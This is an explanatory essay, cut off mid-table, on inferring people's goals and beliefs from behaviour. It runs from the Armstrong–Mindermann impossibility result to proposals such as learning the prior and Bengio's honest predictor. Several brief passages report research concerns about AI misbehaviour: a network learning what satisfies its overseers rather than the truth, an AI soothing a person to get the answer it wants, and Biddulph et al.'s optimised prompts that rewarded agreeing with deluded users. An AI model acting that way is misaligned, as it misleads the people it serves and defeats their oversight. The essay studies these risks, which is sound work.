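where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and σ measures how noisy the choices are. If the motorway is worth 2 units more to a driver than the back road and σ is 1, the driver takes the motorway 88 percent of the time. An observer who sees the 88 percent can work back to the 2. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

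Even when the driver is perfectly rational, more than one reward function fits the driver's choices. Adding the same amount to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves the best route unchanged. Economists handle such ambiguities by fixing a value in advance. For example, a study of people who read serial fiction set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. Rescaling is harmless because it preserves the order of a person's preferences. But a much worse ambiguity appears once the observer allows that the person may be irrational.

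### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R records the person's goals. The planner p is the procedure, rational or not, that turns those goals into actions. Together they produce a policy π, which is a complete description of what the person would do in every situation:

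p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming he already knows all of π, so he can predict everything the person will ever do.

A man who smokes after every meal might say he would like to stop. Several other explanations fit his behaviour just as well as the one most people would give, which is that he wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation.

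| How he turns goals into actions | What he wants |
|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation | To be healthy, with some enjoyment of smoking |
| Perfectly rationally | To do exactly what he does |
| Perfectly anti-rationally, always choosing what he values least | To avoid exactly what he does |
| By a fixed routine that ignores his goals | Nothing |
| By the reverse of the procedure in the first row | The opposite of the goals in the first row |

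Every row predicts that the man smokes the same cigarettes and makes the same remarks about wanting to stop, because talking is part of behaviour. To build the second row, the observer gives a reward of 1 to whatever the man would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. The third row reverses both the rewards and the way he responds to them, and the two reversals cancel out. Any goals fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the goals and produces that behaviour.

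Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that you can't derive what ought to be from what is. The man's behaviour is a fact, but calling some of it a failure requires a standard that the behaviour doesn't contain.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second, third and fourth rows each consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

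The sensible explanation in the first row has to contain more because it must specify how much of the man's smoking comes from enjoyment and how much from weakness, while the policy shows only that he smokes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these buyers would have to explain how much of each price came from the digits and how much from taste, and why the digits seemed to matter more for chocolate than for wine.

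Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the explanation with no goals takes 1,020 and the sensible one takes 1,100. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. The explanation with no goals would then be 2^80 (about a trillion trillion) times as probable as the sensible one. Further observation could never change this ratio, because both explanations already predict everything the man does.

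The last row of the table is about as simple as the first, since it needs only two extra minus signs. A programming language that makes it slightly easier to write "maximise" than "minimise" would give the sensible goals a small advantage, but another language could favour their opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They can only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely enough to prove it. They support the conjecture by pointing to how much human opinion varies. People in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's verdict can change with the order of the questions. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but they would first have to know which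 explanation was sensible.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the explanation that the man has no goals, since following a routine takes no longer than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the goals alone, fails because each strange explanation makes one of the two trivial. Requiring the planner and the goals to be equally complex would exclude all three strange explanations, but an observer could avoid this constraint by using one of them for half of the situations and another for the rest.

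### How costly could a wrong guess be?

An AI that acts on the wrong explanation may do harm. Its regret is the reward a person loses because the AI did not act in the best way for that person's real goals. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any policy π the AI might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

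In words, some set of goals would make the AI's regret at least half as large as regret can ever be.

For example, suppose a robot must serve tea or coffee to someone who values one at 1 and the other at −1. If it always serves tea and the person wanted coffee, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever drink the person wanted. No strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret, so hedging can at most halve the worst case.

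The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a robot will probably get someone's coffee order wrong after watching them order every morning. But calling a mistake improbable requires probabilities for the different goals, and these have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

People do often agree about what others want. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as an error and cannot be learned from observed behaviour. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and that this is not a good thing, or that moral values matter more than tastes. Most people would find the first example too obvious to mention, which is one reason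 Gorman and Armstrong think nobody could write out the full list by hand.

### The same argument applied to beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about goals. The argument below adapts theirs to beliefs and is not a result of theirs. Their planner turns goals into actions. Here, a person's way of reporting turns beliefs into stated probabilities, and the observer hears only those probabilities.

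Suppose a man says the probability of rain is 0.9 whenever the sky is clear and 0.1 whenever it is full of dark clouds. He may be honestly reporting odd beliefs about clouds. He may have ordinary beliefs but invert each probability before he reports it. Or he may have no beliefs about rain and recite numbers by a fixed rule. He would answer every question about the weather the same way in all three cases.

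Unlike with goals, requiring the hidden beliefs to be coherent rules out some inversions. If a fault has exactly one cause, an engineer might give a probability of 0.5 to the pump, 0.3 to the valve and 0.2 to the sensor. Subtracting each figure from 1 gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which can't all be her hidden beliefs because they add up to 2 instead of 1. But she might have swapped the pump and the sensor in everything she said. Her hidden beliefs would then be coherent, but wrong about both parts if her statements were right.

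For beliefs, a preference for simple explanations favours the hypothesis that people report honestly, since "say what you believe" is a very short rule. But this means taking every answer at face value. The plaintiff who predicts a large award would really expect one, and the students who ranked Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller would have incoherent beliefs, rather than coherent ones they had misreported. Lindley, Tversky and Brown instead look for an underlying probability behind such answers, and their normative assumption is the investigator's model of reporting errors.

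### Belief and desire in a single bet

Observers can try to avoid relying on what people say by looking at how they bet. But a bet depends on what a person wants as well as on what he believes. Suppose a man is just willing to accept a bet that pays him $1 if it rains and costs him $2 if it stays dry. If p is his probability of rain, and a dollar is worth u(wet) to him on a wet day and u(dry) on a dry one, then

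p × u(wet) × 1 = (1 − p) × u(dry) × 2.

If a dollar is worth the same to him in any weather, p is 2/3. But perhaps he sells ice cream and is short of money whenever it rains, so a dollar is worth more to him then. Other combinations of p and the value of a dollar explain his choice equally well.

| His probability of rain | Value of a dollar when wet, compared with when dry |
|---|---|
| 4/5 | Half as much |
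| 2/3 | The same |
| 1/2 | Twice as much |
| 1/3 | Four times as much |

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Savage avoided it by assuming that a prize is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage with a counterexample about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks he is equally likely to win either bet, because money would mean little to him if she died. Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious.

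Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the problem remains even if some prize has a constant value, because the observer may not know which prize it is. Suppose a dollar is worth the same to the man in any weather, and a taxi voucher sells for $2 on wet days and $1 on dry ones. His bets in dollars imply a probability of 2/3 for rain. If he bets in vouchers, he will risk up to four vouchers to win one if it rains. Both sets of bets are consistent, but an observer who assumes that vouchers have a constant value will conclude that his probability is 4/5.

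Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also collecting choices that people make under imagined probabilities. For example, an investigator could ask the man to imagine that the chance of rain is exactly 1/2 and to choose again. If he still finds the same bet barely fair, a dollar must be worth twice as much to him on wet days, and his real probability must be 1/2. This works if he can set aside his own opinion about the weather and if he values money the same way in the imagined case. His choices in real weather can't confirm either condition.

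Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite goals could explain the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which Bob can beat with only one possible pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the winning pair. An observer could learn more by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but would still be assuming that she pursues her goals sensibly.

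If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code and see whether it calculated the odds or analysed Bob's behaviour, but only if variables with names like "chance of winning" stood for what their names suggest. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out which patterns in her brain stand for money, cards and Bob.

### Attempts to learn goals and errors together

The impossibility result applies only when anything could count as an error, so researchers have tried to limit the possibilities. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) allowed for false beliefs, random choice and one specific bias, hyperbolic discounting, which makes nearby rewards disproportionately attractive. Their model divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, and a woman values a vegetarian meal at 10 and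 a donut at 6. When the café is five steps away and the donut shop three, the meal is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the donut 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets out for the café. Three steps later she reaches the donut shop, where the donut is worth 6 and the meal only 3.3, so she goes in.

An algorithm that considers only rational choice and noise would infer from many such walks that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' algorithm, shown someone who chose donuts twice and the café once, gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. It also identified ambiguous behaviour. Someone who takes a longer route past a closed noodle shop may be avoiding the donuts, or may like noodles and not know that the shop is closed. When 120 people were told that a walker had gone to the café before, they also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for similar walks.

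The normative assumption is that a person's real preference is the one without the discount, and that she pursues it except for the listed errors. Someone who thinks people show what they really want when the donut is in front of them would draw the opposite conclusion from the same walk. The human judges' agreement shows that the assumption is widely shared, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect.

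Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. They simulated people with various biases moving around small grids, and measured how much of the available reward a rational agent would collect by pursuing the goals their algorithm inferred. They had to assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the investigator knows the person's goals on some of the tasks.

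| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfectly rational person | 67% |
| Assume a rational person with random noise | 80% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a rational one | 86% |
| Learn the planner, with known goals on some tasks | 90% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the method in that row inferred almost worthless goals, yet it predicted 72 percent of the person's moves on new grids, compared with 64 percent for the method that started from a rational planner. Learning the planner also reduced the share of the reward recovered for that person, from 98 percent with an exact planning model to about 87 percent. All the people in the study were simulated, and the researchers chose their goals.

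Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, considered people who compare short clips of a robot's behaviour, which is a common way to teach an AI what someone wants. Suppose two people both want a robot to find treasure quickly. The robot takes one step in clip A and two in clip B. One person thinks the treasure is ten steps from the end of A and three from the end of B, so they prefer B, which gives a total of five steps rather than eleven. The other wrongly thinks the robot can walk through the wall at the end of A and reach the treasure in one more step, so they prefer A.

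Marklund and Van Roy therefore score each clip by

the rewards during the clip + V(final position),

where V is how well the person expects things to go afterwards. An algorithm estimates the rewards and V separately, so a mistaken expectation goes into V and leaves the estimated goals untouched. In a simulation, two people with the same goal, one of whom believed in passable walls, made different choices, and the algorithm recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to do so with reasonable accuracy. If both clips end in the same place, V cancels out and learning is faster.

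The method assumes that a person's preferences over whole futures fit some reward function, that she judges each clip by the future she expects to follow it, and that she picks the clip she prefers more often than not. The last assumption excludes the anti-rational person. The method can also separate her goals from her mistakes only when the mistakes are about what happens after the clip. If she wrongly thinks that crossing a red tile damages the robot, her choices will suggest that she dislikes red tiles, and the algorithm will record avoiding them as one of her goals.

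Newer models allow for different errors. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model a person who forgets things, such as where he left his phone, and searches sensibly given what he remembers. In simulations, their method inferred how bad his memory was from fewer than 100 actions. The method takes his task and the general way memories fade as given, and assumes that he acts almost optimally on his mistaken beliefs. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds limits on attention to models that explain actions as rational planning.

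In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from a person's first demonstrations and then from further ones that target particular features of the task. The model allows the person's attention to differ between the two sets, but assumes that she wants the same thing in both. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, shared by earlier methods, that a person's way of acting stays fixed, and studies people who are still learning. Its assumptions about them are weaker than near-optimality, but it still has to assume something about how they learn. Both models are more realistic about human weakness than the earlier ones, and both work by specifying in advance which weaknesses a person can have.

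### Purifying preferences

Economists face the same choice when they advise governments. Traditional welfare economics treats what people choose as what is good for them. Behavioural economists have shown that choices depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as which dish a cafeteria displays first. Many of them responded by trying to work out what people would choose if they made no errors, an approach that critics call preference purification.

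Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a version of this correction for medical decisions in 2001. Suppose a patient finds living with an illness exactly as good as a treatment with a 90 percent chance of full health and a 10 percent chance of death. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, the usual calculation values life with the illness at 0.90. But people tend to underweight high probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply that they treat a 0.90 chance of a gain roughly as if it were 0.71. If this underweighting is a mistake, the patient's real value for life with the illness is about 0.71, which makes a risky treatment look much more attractive. If it is a legitimate dislike of risk, as Allais would say, the correction replaces the patient's attitude to the risk of death with the economist's.

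In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that purification models a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them before they become actions. They saw no evidence in psychology for such an agent. For example, a customer might choose cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She may know what is on offer, reason without mistakes, and want whichever she sees first. Giving her more information, attention or intelligence need not produce a preference that is independent of the display.

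The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. This seems right when the mistake is easy to identify, as when a customer takes a cake without knowing that it contains nuts. Telling her about the nuts would change her choice, and she would be grateful. But there is no similar fact to tell the customer who likes whatever is in front of her. Sugden proposes that economists stop trying to reconstruct her preferences and instead judge economic arrangements by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they turn out to want. That avoids the problem for a government designing a market, but not for an AI that has to choose the customer's lunch.

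### Repairing a cycle

Inconsistent preferences can be harder to repair than inconsistent probabilities. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may be following a reasonable rule. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of the students had preferences that formed such a cycle. May had designed the partners so that each beat one of the others on two of the three qualities, so a student who always preferred the partner who was better on more qualities would end up with a cycle.

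A trader can exploit a cycle much as a bettor exploits incoherent probabilities. If the woman has C and will pay $1 for each improvement, she will trade C for B, B for A, and then A for C, leaving her with C again and $3 less. Reversing any one of her three preferences removes the cycle.

| Preference reversed | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

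Each repair changes one preference, so all three are equally small, but each puts a different option first. Averaging the three orders doesn't help either, because every option comes first once, second once and last once. The result is a three-way tie, although she was not indifferent between any two options.

Knowing the strength of her preferences may not break the tie, because different methods of using that information can give different orders. Suppose she would pay $6 to have A instead of B, $3 to have B instead of C, and $1 to have C instead of A. Reversing the weakest preference gives the order A, B, C. Least squares subtracts a third of the $10 total from each figure. That makes A better than B by $2.67, C better than B by $0.33, and A better than C by $2.33, so the order is A, C, B. Both methods rank A first, but they disagree about B and C, and least squares reverses two of her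 three preferences.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach for economists in 2009. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the woman picks A when all three are available, A counts as better than B, and B as better than C. A and C remain unranked, because she chose C from the pair and A from the three. This approach avoids calling any of her choices a mistake, but it sometimes can't rank the options. If a choice does look like a mistake, Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard it based on other evidence, such as signs that the woman misread the options, but deciding which evidence is good enough requires a normative assumption.

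People in the experiments on lottery choices tended to regard breaking the rule against cycles as a mistake. The woman may well agree, then, that one of her preferences should change, but she still has to find out which one.

### No outcome settles a preference

After a hundred days, a listener can use the answers of the man who predicts rain under clear skies to forecast the weather, without knowing whether he has odd beliefs or inverts ordinary ones. Preferences differ from beliefs because they have no corresponding record. Whatever happens to the smoker will be good according to some explanations of his behaviour and bad according to others.

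Some preferences can be tested because they depend on beliefs. A chess player who wants to capture his opponent's queen usually wants to because he thinks it will help him win, and if the capture loses the game, it was a mistake by his own standard. But nothing in the game shows that he was wrong to want to win. Beliefs can also lack a test, either because the evidence is missing or because the person refuses to accept it. The man who would dispute any inquiry into his city's water supply is an example, but there is still a fact about what is in the water.

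People's later feelings are the closest thing to an outcome against which to check their preferences. But if the smoker regrets his habit at sixty, his regret is just another attitude. Before concluding that he was wrong at thirty, an investigator must decide why the later attitude should count for more than the earlier one. A man who quit at thirty might equally regret, at sixty, having been so careful.

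A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong shows how much can depend on this decision. In their model, a system recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Whether a user finishes it depends partly on preferences, such as genre, and partly on weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Users finished about 77 percent of the videos recommended by a system that had full information about them and was designed to keep them watching. They finished only about 46 percent when another system recommended the video that best fitted their preferences. On a scale where doing something else is worth 0, the first system gave users an average of −2.4 and the second about +3.

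Gorman and Armstrong could calculate these scores because they had decided in advance that liking a genre is a preference and falling for a cliffhanger is a weakness. If they had counted both as preferences, the first system would have scored best, even though no user's viewing would have changed.

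## How could an AI adopt a person's beliefs without their errors?

An AI that learns from people can pick up their beliefs as well as their goals. Suppose Clara refuses to board her family's flight because she says it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, when only 1 flight in 10 million crashes. An AI that copied her beliefs would copy this one too. Researchers have proposed several ways for an AI to learn from someone like Clara without adopting such errors, but the proposals differ on what her error is.

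### Why use a human prior at all?

If the AI ignored Clara and studied only flight records, it would still need a way to decide how to treat cases unlike the ones it has seen. Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, gives the example of an AI that learns dog breeds from labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be on snow. Two rules fit the photographs equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky. A neural network may learn the rule about white and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. A person would reject that rule at once, because people expect a breed's name to refer to the dog and not to the ground. That expectation is part of a human prior, and the photographs don't supply it.

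Nobody can check the answers to some questions, such as whether a new type of aircraft will still be safe in forty years. Engineers can reward an AI for accurate answers only when they know the answers; otherwise, they can reward only answers that look right to them. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, the AI researcher Paul Christiano fears that a neural network may find it simpler to learn what satisfies its overseers than to learn to answer accurately. He attributes this risk to the network's prior, its built-in tendency to fit some patterns more readily than others, and wants to replace it with something closer to human beliefs. But Clara's good sense about huskies and her estimate for the flight both come from her prior, so the AI needs a way to adopt the first without the second.

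### Writing the errors down as functions

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her mistakes, has sketched a model that lists the mistakes explicitly. Under Bayes' theorem,

new odds = strength of the evidence × old odds,

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Armstrong lets a person multiply by u(strength) instead, where u is a function that describes how she reacts to evidence.

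Suppose Clara is sure that either 1 flight in 1,000 crashes or 1 in 10 million does, and her initial odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. She then learns that 5,000 flights in a row have left her local airport without a crash. If 1 flight in 1,000 crashed, the probability of such a run would be only 0.007, so her odds should fall from 9 to about 0.06. But if she reacts too weakly, and u takes the fifth root of the strength, her odds fall only to 3.3. She then puts the chance of a crash at about 1 in 1,300, which she rounds to 1 in 1,000.

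An AI that knew all this could keep her starting odds and apply Bayes' theorem itself. It would put the chance of a crash at 1 in 17,500 after the 5,000 safe flights, and at 1 in 10 million after 20,000.

One answer from Clara isn't enough to determine u, because she would also arrive at 1 in 1,300 if she updated correctly from starting odds of 492 to 1. Her estimate after another 5,000 safe flights would show which description fits.

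| | Starts at 9 to 1 and reacts weakly | Starts at 492 to 1 and updates correctly |
|---|---|---|
| After 5,000 safe flights | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,300 |
| After 10,000 safe flights | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 46,000 |

This test works only if u has a simple, fixed form. Armstrong also allows u to depend on Clara's current odds and on everything she has seen before. The AI could then match any series of answers to any starting odds. Even an accurate estimate of u doesn't show that Clara has made a mistake. If she suspects the airport of hiding accidents, the records are weaker evidence than they seem and her small reaction is reasonable. Armstrong wants the model to use only departures from Bayes' theorem that people can understand, because he thinks people's own definitions determine what is a bias and what is a preference.

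Armstrong lists several other departures. A person may revise some statements and not others, so Clara could accept that flying is safe in general without reconsidering whether her own flight is safe. Some options may never occur to her. Her mind may contain several agents with different goals and biases, perhaps one that calculates and one that panics, along with a rule for how much each influences her actions. She may also want to be someone who doesn't act out of fear, and occasionally change herself to be more like that. Armstrong deliberately left this last part vague and presented the whole model as a first attempt.

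He also singles out models in which a person's goals don't depend on what the AI does. Without that condition, an AI could make its task easier by changing the person. The same danger applies to beliefs. If an AI soothed Clara until she said 1 in 10 million, it would have produced the answer it was supposed to discover.

### Inferring credences from a person's claims

Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, wanted an AI that could predict what its user would conclude after a very long period of reflection. Such an AI needs some idea of what the user believes now. One theoretical approach is to consider every computer program that could be producing the user's words and favour the shortest. Leake worries that some of these programs would amount to agents with aims of their own, which would predict the user well until they could gain by misleading the AI. She therefore proposed an "epistemic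 state prior", which covers possible states of belief instead of programs. The AI infers the user's other credences from the user's claims.

In her scheme, a credence belongs to an expression, that is, to a particular way of writing a claim. A user with logical uncertainty can be certain of "7 × 8 = 56" but assign only 0.6 to "17 × 23 = 391", though both are true. Similarly, Clara can assign 1 in 1,000 to "the plane will crash" and 999,999 in a million to "the plane will land safely", and the AI can represent both credences without immediately deciding which one she means.

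A few fixed rules connect the expressions. For example, the user must give "A and B" the same credence as "B and A". Leake leaves out the rule that turns "A, and either B or C" into "either A and B, or A and C", because applying it takes some reasoning and she doesn't want to assume the user has done it. Beyond the fixed rules, the prior favours belief states closer to logical consistency, but it doesn't require full consistency because that would leave no room for logical uncertainty. Leake also suggests limiting how much information the whole belief state contains and how much it changes from one second to the next.

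Suppose Clara also claims that 100,000 flights take off every day, that any crash would be on the news, and that she hears of about one crash a month. Her figure of 1 in 1,000 for her own flight, applied to all flights, implies 100 crashes a day, while her other claims imply one crash in 3 million flights. To make her claims more consistent, the AI should revise some of them, but Leake doesn't settle which ones or by how much. If the AI trusted both figures equally and averaged them in log-odds, it would arrive at about 1 in 55,000, which fits neither her estimate for her own flight nor the crashes she hears about. If she had made only the claim about her own flight, no other claim would conflict with it and the AI would keep 1 in 1,000.

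Leake says that the mathematics doesn't yet make sense as written and that she is only sketching principles for someone to work out properly. One reader asked what would happen if the user were wrong in some fundamental way that wasn't obvious, or if the user's claims had little connection with the parts of reality that matter. Making credences more consistent can't fix either problem. If Clara also believed that governments hide nearly all crashes, her credence of 1 in 1,000 would fit with everything else she said and the AI would keep it.

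### Searching for better assumptions

Someone who could study billions of records, learn their lessons and then apply them would make good predictions, but nobody has the time. In 2020 Christiano proposed having a computer search for a text, z, that contains the lessons. He called this "learning the prior", and it later became known as imitative generalisation. The text might be a few pages of forecasting rules, background facts and estimates. People judge how plausible z is in itself and how likely each recorded outcome would be if z were true. The computer looks for the z that maximises

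log prior(z) + the sum, over all the data, of log P(outcome given z).

This is Bayes' theorem written in logarithms, so the search finds the z that a person would consider most probable if she could take in all the data.

The search needs far more judgments than people could supply, so neural networks learn to imitate human judgments. If the networks' judgments are incoherent, the scores will be unreliable. People then use the winning z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and another network learns to answer the rest as they would. In the husky example, z would be a written guide to dog breeds, and people would give a very low prior to any guide that relied on snow. People using the winning guide would already have labelled some huskies on grass, so the network wouldn't have to work out for itself how to label them.

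A reader objected that the final network could still fail in rare cases. Suppose it gives a disastrous answer to one question in 100,000. If people check it on 10,000 questions and then use it for another 100,000, it has a 90 percent chance of passing the check and a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average quality and that some other method must deal with rare failures.

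Errors in the human prior are a separate problem. Suppose the data consist of 20,000 flights that all landed safely, and Clara makes the judgments. She believes that a bad feeling about a flight is a warning, but she had no such feeling about any flight in the data.

| Candidate z | Her prior | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 1,000 crashes | 0.70 | −0.36 | −20.01 | −20.37 |
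| 1 flight in 10 million crashes | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.00 | −2.30 |
| 1 flight in 10 million crashes, but 1 in 1,000 if she has a bad feeling about it | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.00 | −1.61 |

The data easily outweigh Clara's general belief about flying, even though she gave it a prior of 0.70. But the AI favors the rule about bad feelings, because it fits the data as well as the correct rule and Clara finds it twice as plausible. If she has a bad feeling about her family's flight, the AI will give the flight a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. A human prior is most useful when the data fit two rules equally well, but that is also when an error in the prior directly affects the answer.

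Clara could also misjudge the individual flights. Suppose someone tells her to assume that 1 flight in 10 million crashes, and she still gives each flight only a 0.999 chance of landing. If she does this regardless of z, all three candidates get a log-likelihood of −20.01, so the data make no difference and she selects the first based on her prior alone.

The method also depends on whether z can hold everything worth knowing. Barnes doubts that text could efficiently convey everything a network has learned about images, let alone how proteins fold. Instead, z could be a neural network whose parts are labeled with what they detect, but then people would have to judge whether the labels are true. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano later concluded that z would have to reflect the structure of the network whose knowledge people want to use. Barnes calls the method "more of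 a research proposal than an algorithm" and said in an interview that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2025) tested whether a system can keep what it learns in readable text. The researchers had one language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for another and kept the versions that scored best. In one of their three tests, the scoring deliberately rewarded the model for agreeing with deluded users who trusted AI and for correcting those who were sceptical of it. The best instructions stated this policy in plain English, and deleting the relevant lines stopped the behaviour.

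In two of the three tests, however, no set of instructions scored as well as ordinary training, which changes the numbers inside the network. Deleting instructions also sometimes failed to remove all their effects. Advice to use words such as "quantum", for example, still made the model more likely to endorse delusions. Biddulph and colleagues did not ask people how plausible the instructions were, so the experiment supports the idea of a readable z but doesn't test the human prior. If Clara's z were readable, someone else could delete the line about bad feelings, but the AI would then rely on that person's prior instead of hers.

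### Treating statements as evidence

An AI can learn from what Clara says without adopting any of it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that stores most human statements as events. It would record as a fact that Clara said the flight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, with the date and source, and would treat the truth of her claim as a separate unknown. In the paper's example, the system records that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but gives the claim itself a negligible probability because it conflicts with most other data. The system accepts the content of a statement as fact only if it is a direct measurement, a proof or the result of a computation. This extends the external approach of Lindley, Tversky and Brown to almost everything people write.

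The same words can then have very different effects depending on who says them. Suppose all crashes come from a hidden fault that 1 plane in 100,000 has, and a plane with the fault crashes on 1 flight in 100. Before anyone speaks, the chance of a crash on a given flight is 1 in 10 million. Then someone says it is 1 in 1,000.

| Speaker | Chance of saying so if the plane is faulty | Chance of saying so if it is sound | Chance of a crash after the statement |
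|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 million |
| A mechanic who has just inspected the engine | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 20,000 |

Clara would say the same about almost any plane, so the AI can learn a lot about her from her statement but nothing about this plane. After hearing the mechanic, the AI considers a crash 500 times as likely as it did before, although it still doesn't accept the probability he gave.

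The AI has to learn how each speaker's words relate to the facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that, given enough data, the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world, because one fact can explain many statements by different people. This assumption is weakest for errors that many people share. If most passengers say that flying is dangerous, their fear may explain their words as well as any real danger would. The AI needs flight records to tell the two explanations apart.

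Without such records, the answer depends heavily on the AI's own prior. Bengio and colleagues want this prior to be broad and neutral, and suggest favouring causal models with short descriptions. But the rule about snow shows that a model with a short description isn't always sensible. The researchers accept that even a perfectly calculated answer can be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient. They set out requirements for such a system but don't yet give an algorithm for turning ordinary text into the two kinds of record.

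### Knowledge that people can't put into words

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) argues that an AI trained to predict human judgments can recover tacit knowledge, which people use when they judge but can't explain. In his model, a judgment is a weighted sum of features, and the weights a person applies differ from the ones she reports when asked how she judges.

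For example, suppose an experienced pilot rates how dangerous the weather is by adding 3 for a crosswind and 1 for fog, and subtracting the same amounts when they are absent. But she believes she gives fog three times as much weight as crosswind.

| Weather | Her rating | Rating implied by her explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswind and fog | 4 | 4 |
| Crosswind only | 2 | −2 |
| Fog only | −2 | 2 |
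| Neither | −4 | −4 |

An AI that learned from enough of her ratings would recover the weights of 3 and 1. It could then use her knowledge to search thousands of possible routes for the safest, which she couldn't do herself. An AI that relied on her explanation would prefer a crosswind to fog. This is a problem for Christiano's method if z contains only what people can write down.

Cunningham assumes for simplicity that tacit knowledge is perfect, but an imitator would learn tacit errors just as well. If Clara's estimates rise whenever a crash has been on the news, the AI will learn a weight for news coverage just as it learns the pilot's weight for wind. Cunningham also notes that imitation works well when the people who write most about a subject know most about it, and badly for subjects such as astrology. Imitation could also work badly for flying, because passengers have little reason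 to write about an uneventful flight.

The wording of a request to an imitator may also matter. Suppose an AI has found a pattern in the movements of Venus that no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks it where Venus will be, it should still answer as an astronomer would. But if someone asks it to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may use the pattern. An AI trained on both passengers' opinions and airport logs might give 1 in 1,000 when asked for the risk of a flight, and a figure close to the true rate when asked to fill in the next line of the log.

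### What each proposal makes of Clara

Each of the four proposals needs a normative assumption to separate Clara's error from the rest of what she believes.

| Proposal | What the AI keeps | What it discards | Normative assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's functions | Her starting odds | Her weak reaction to safe flights | People can list which ways of reacting to evidence are biases |
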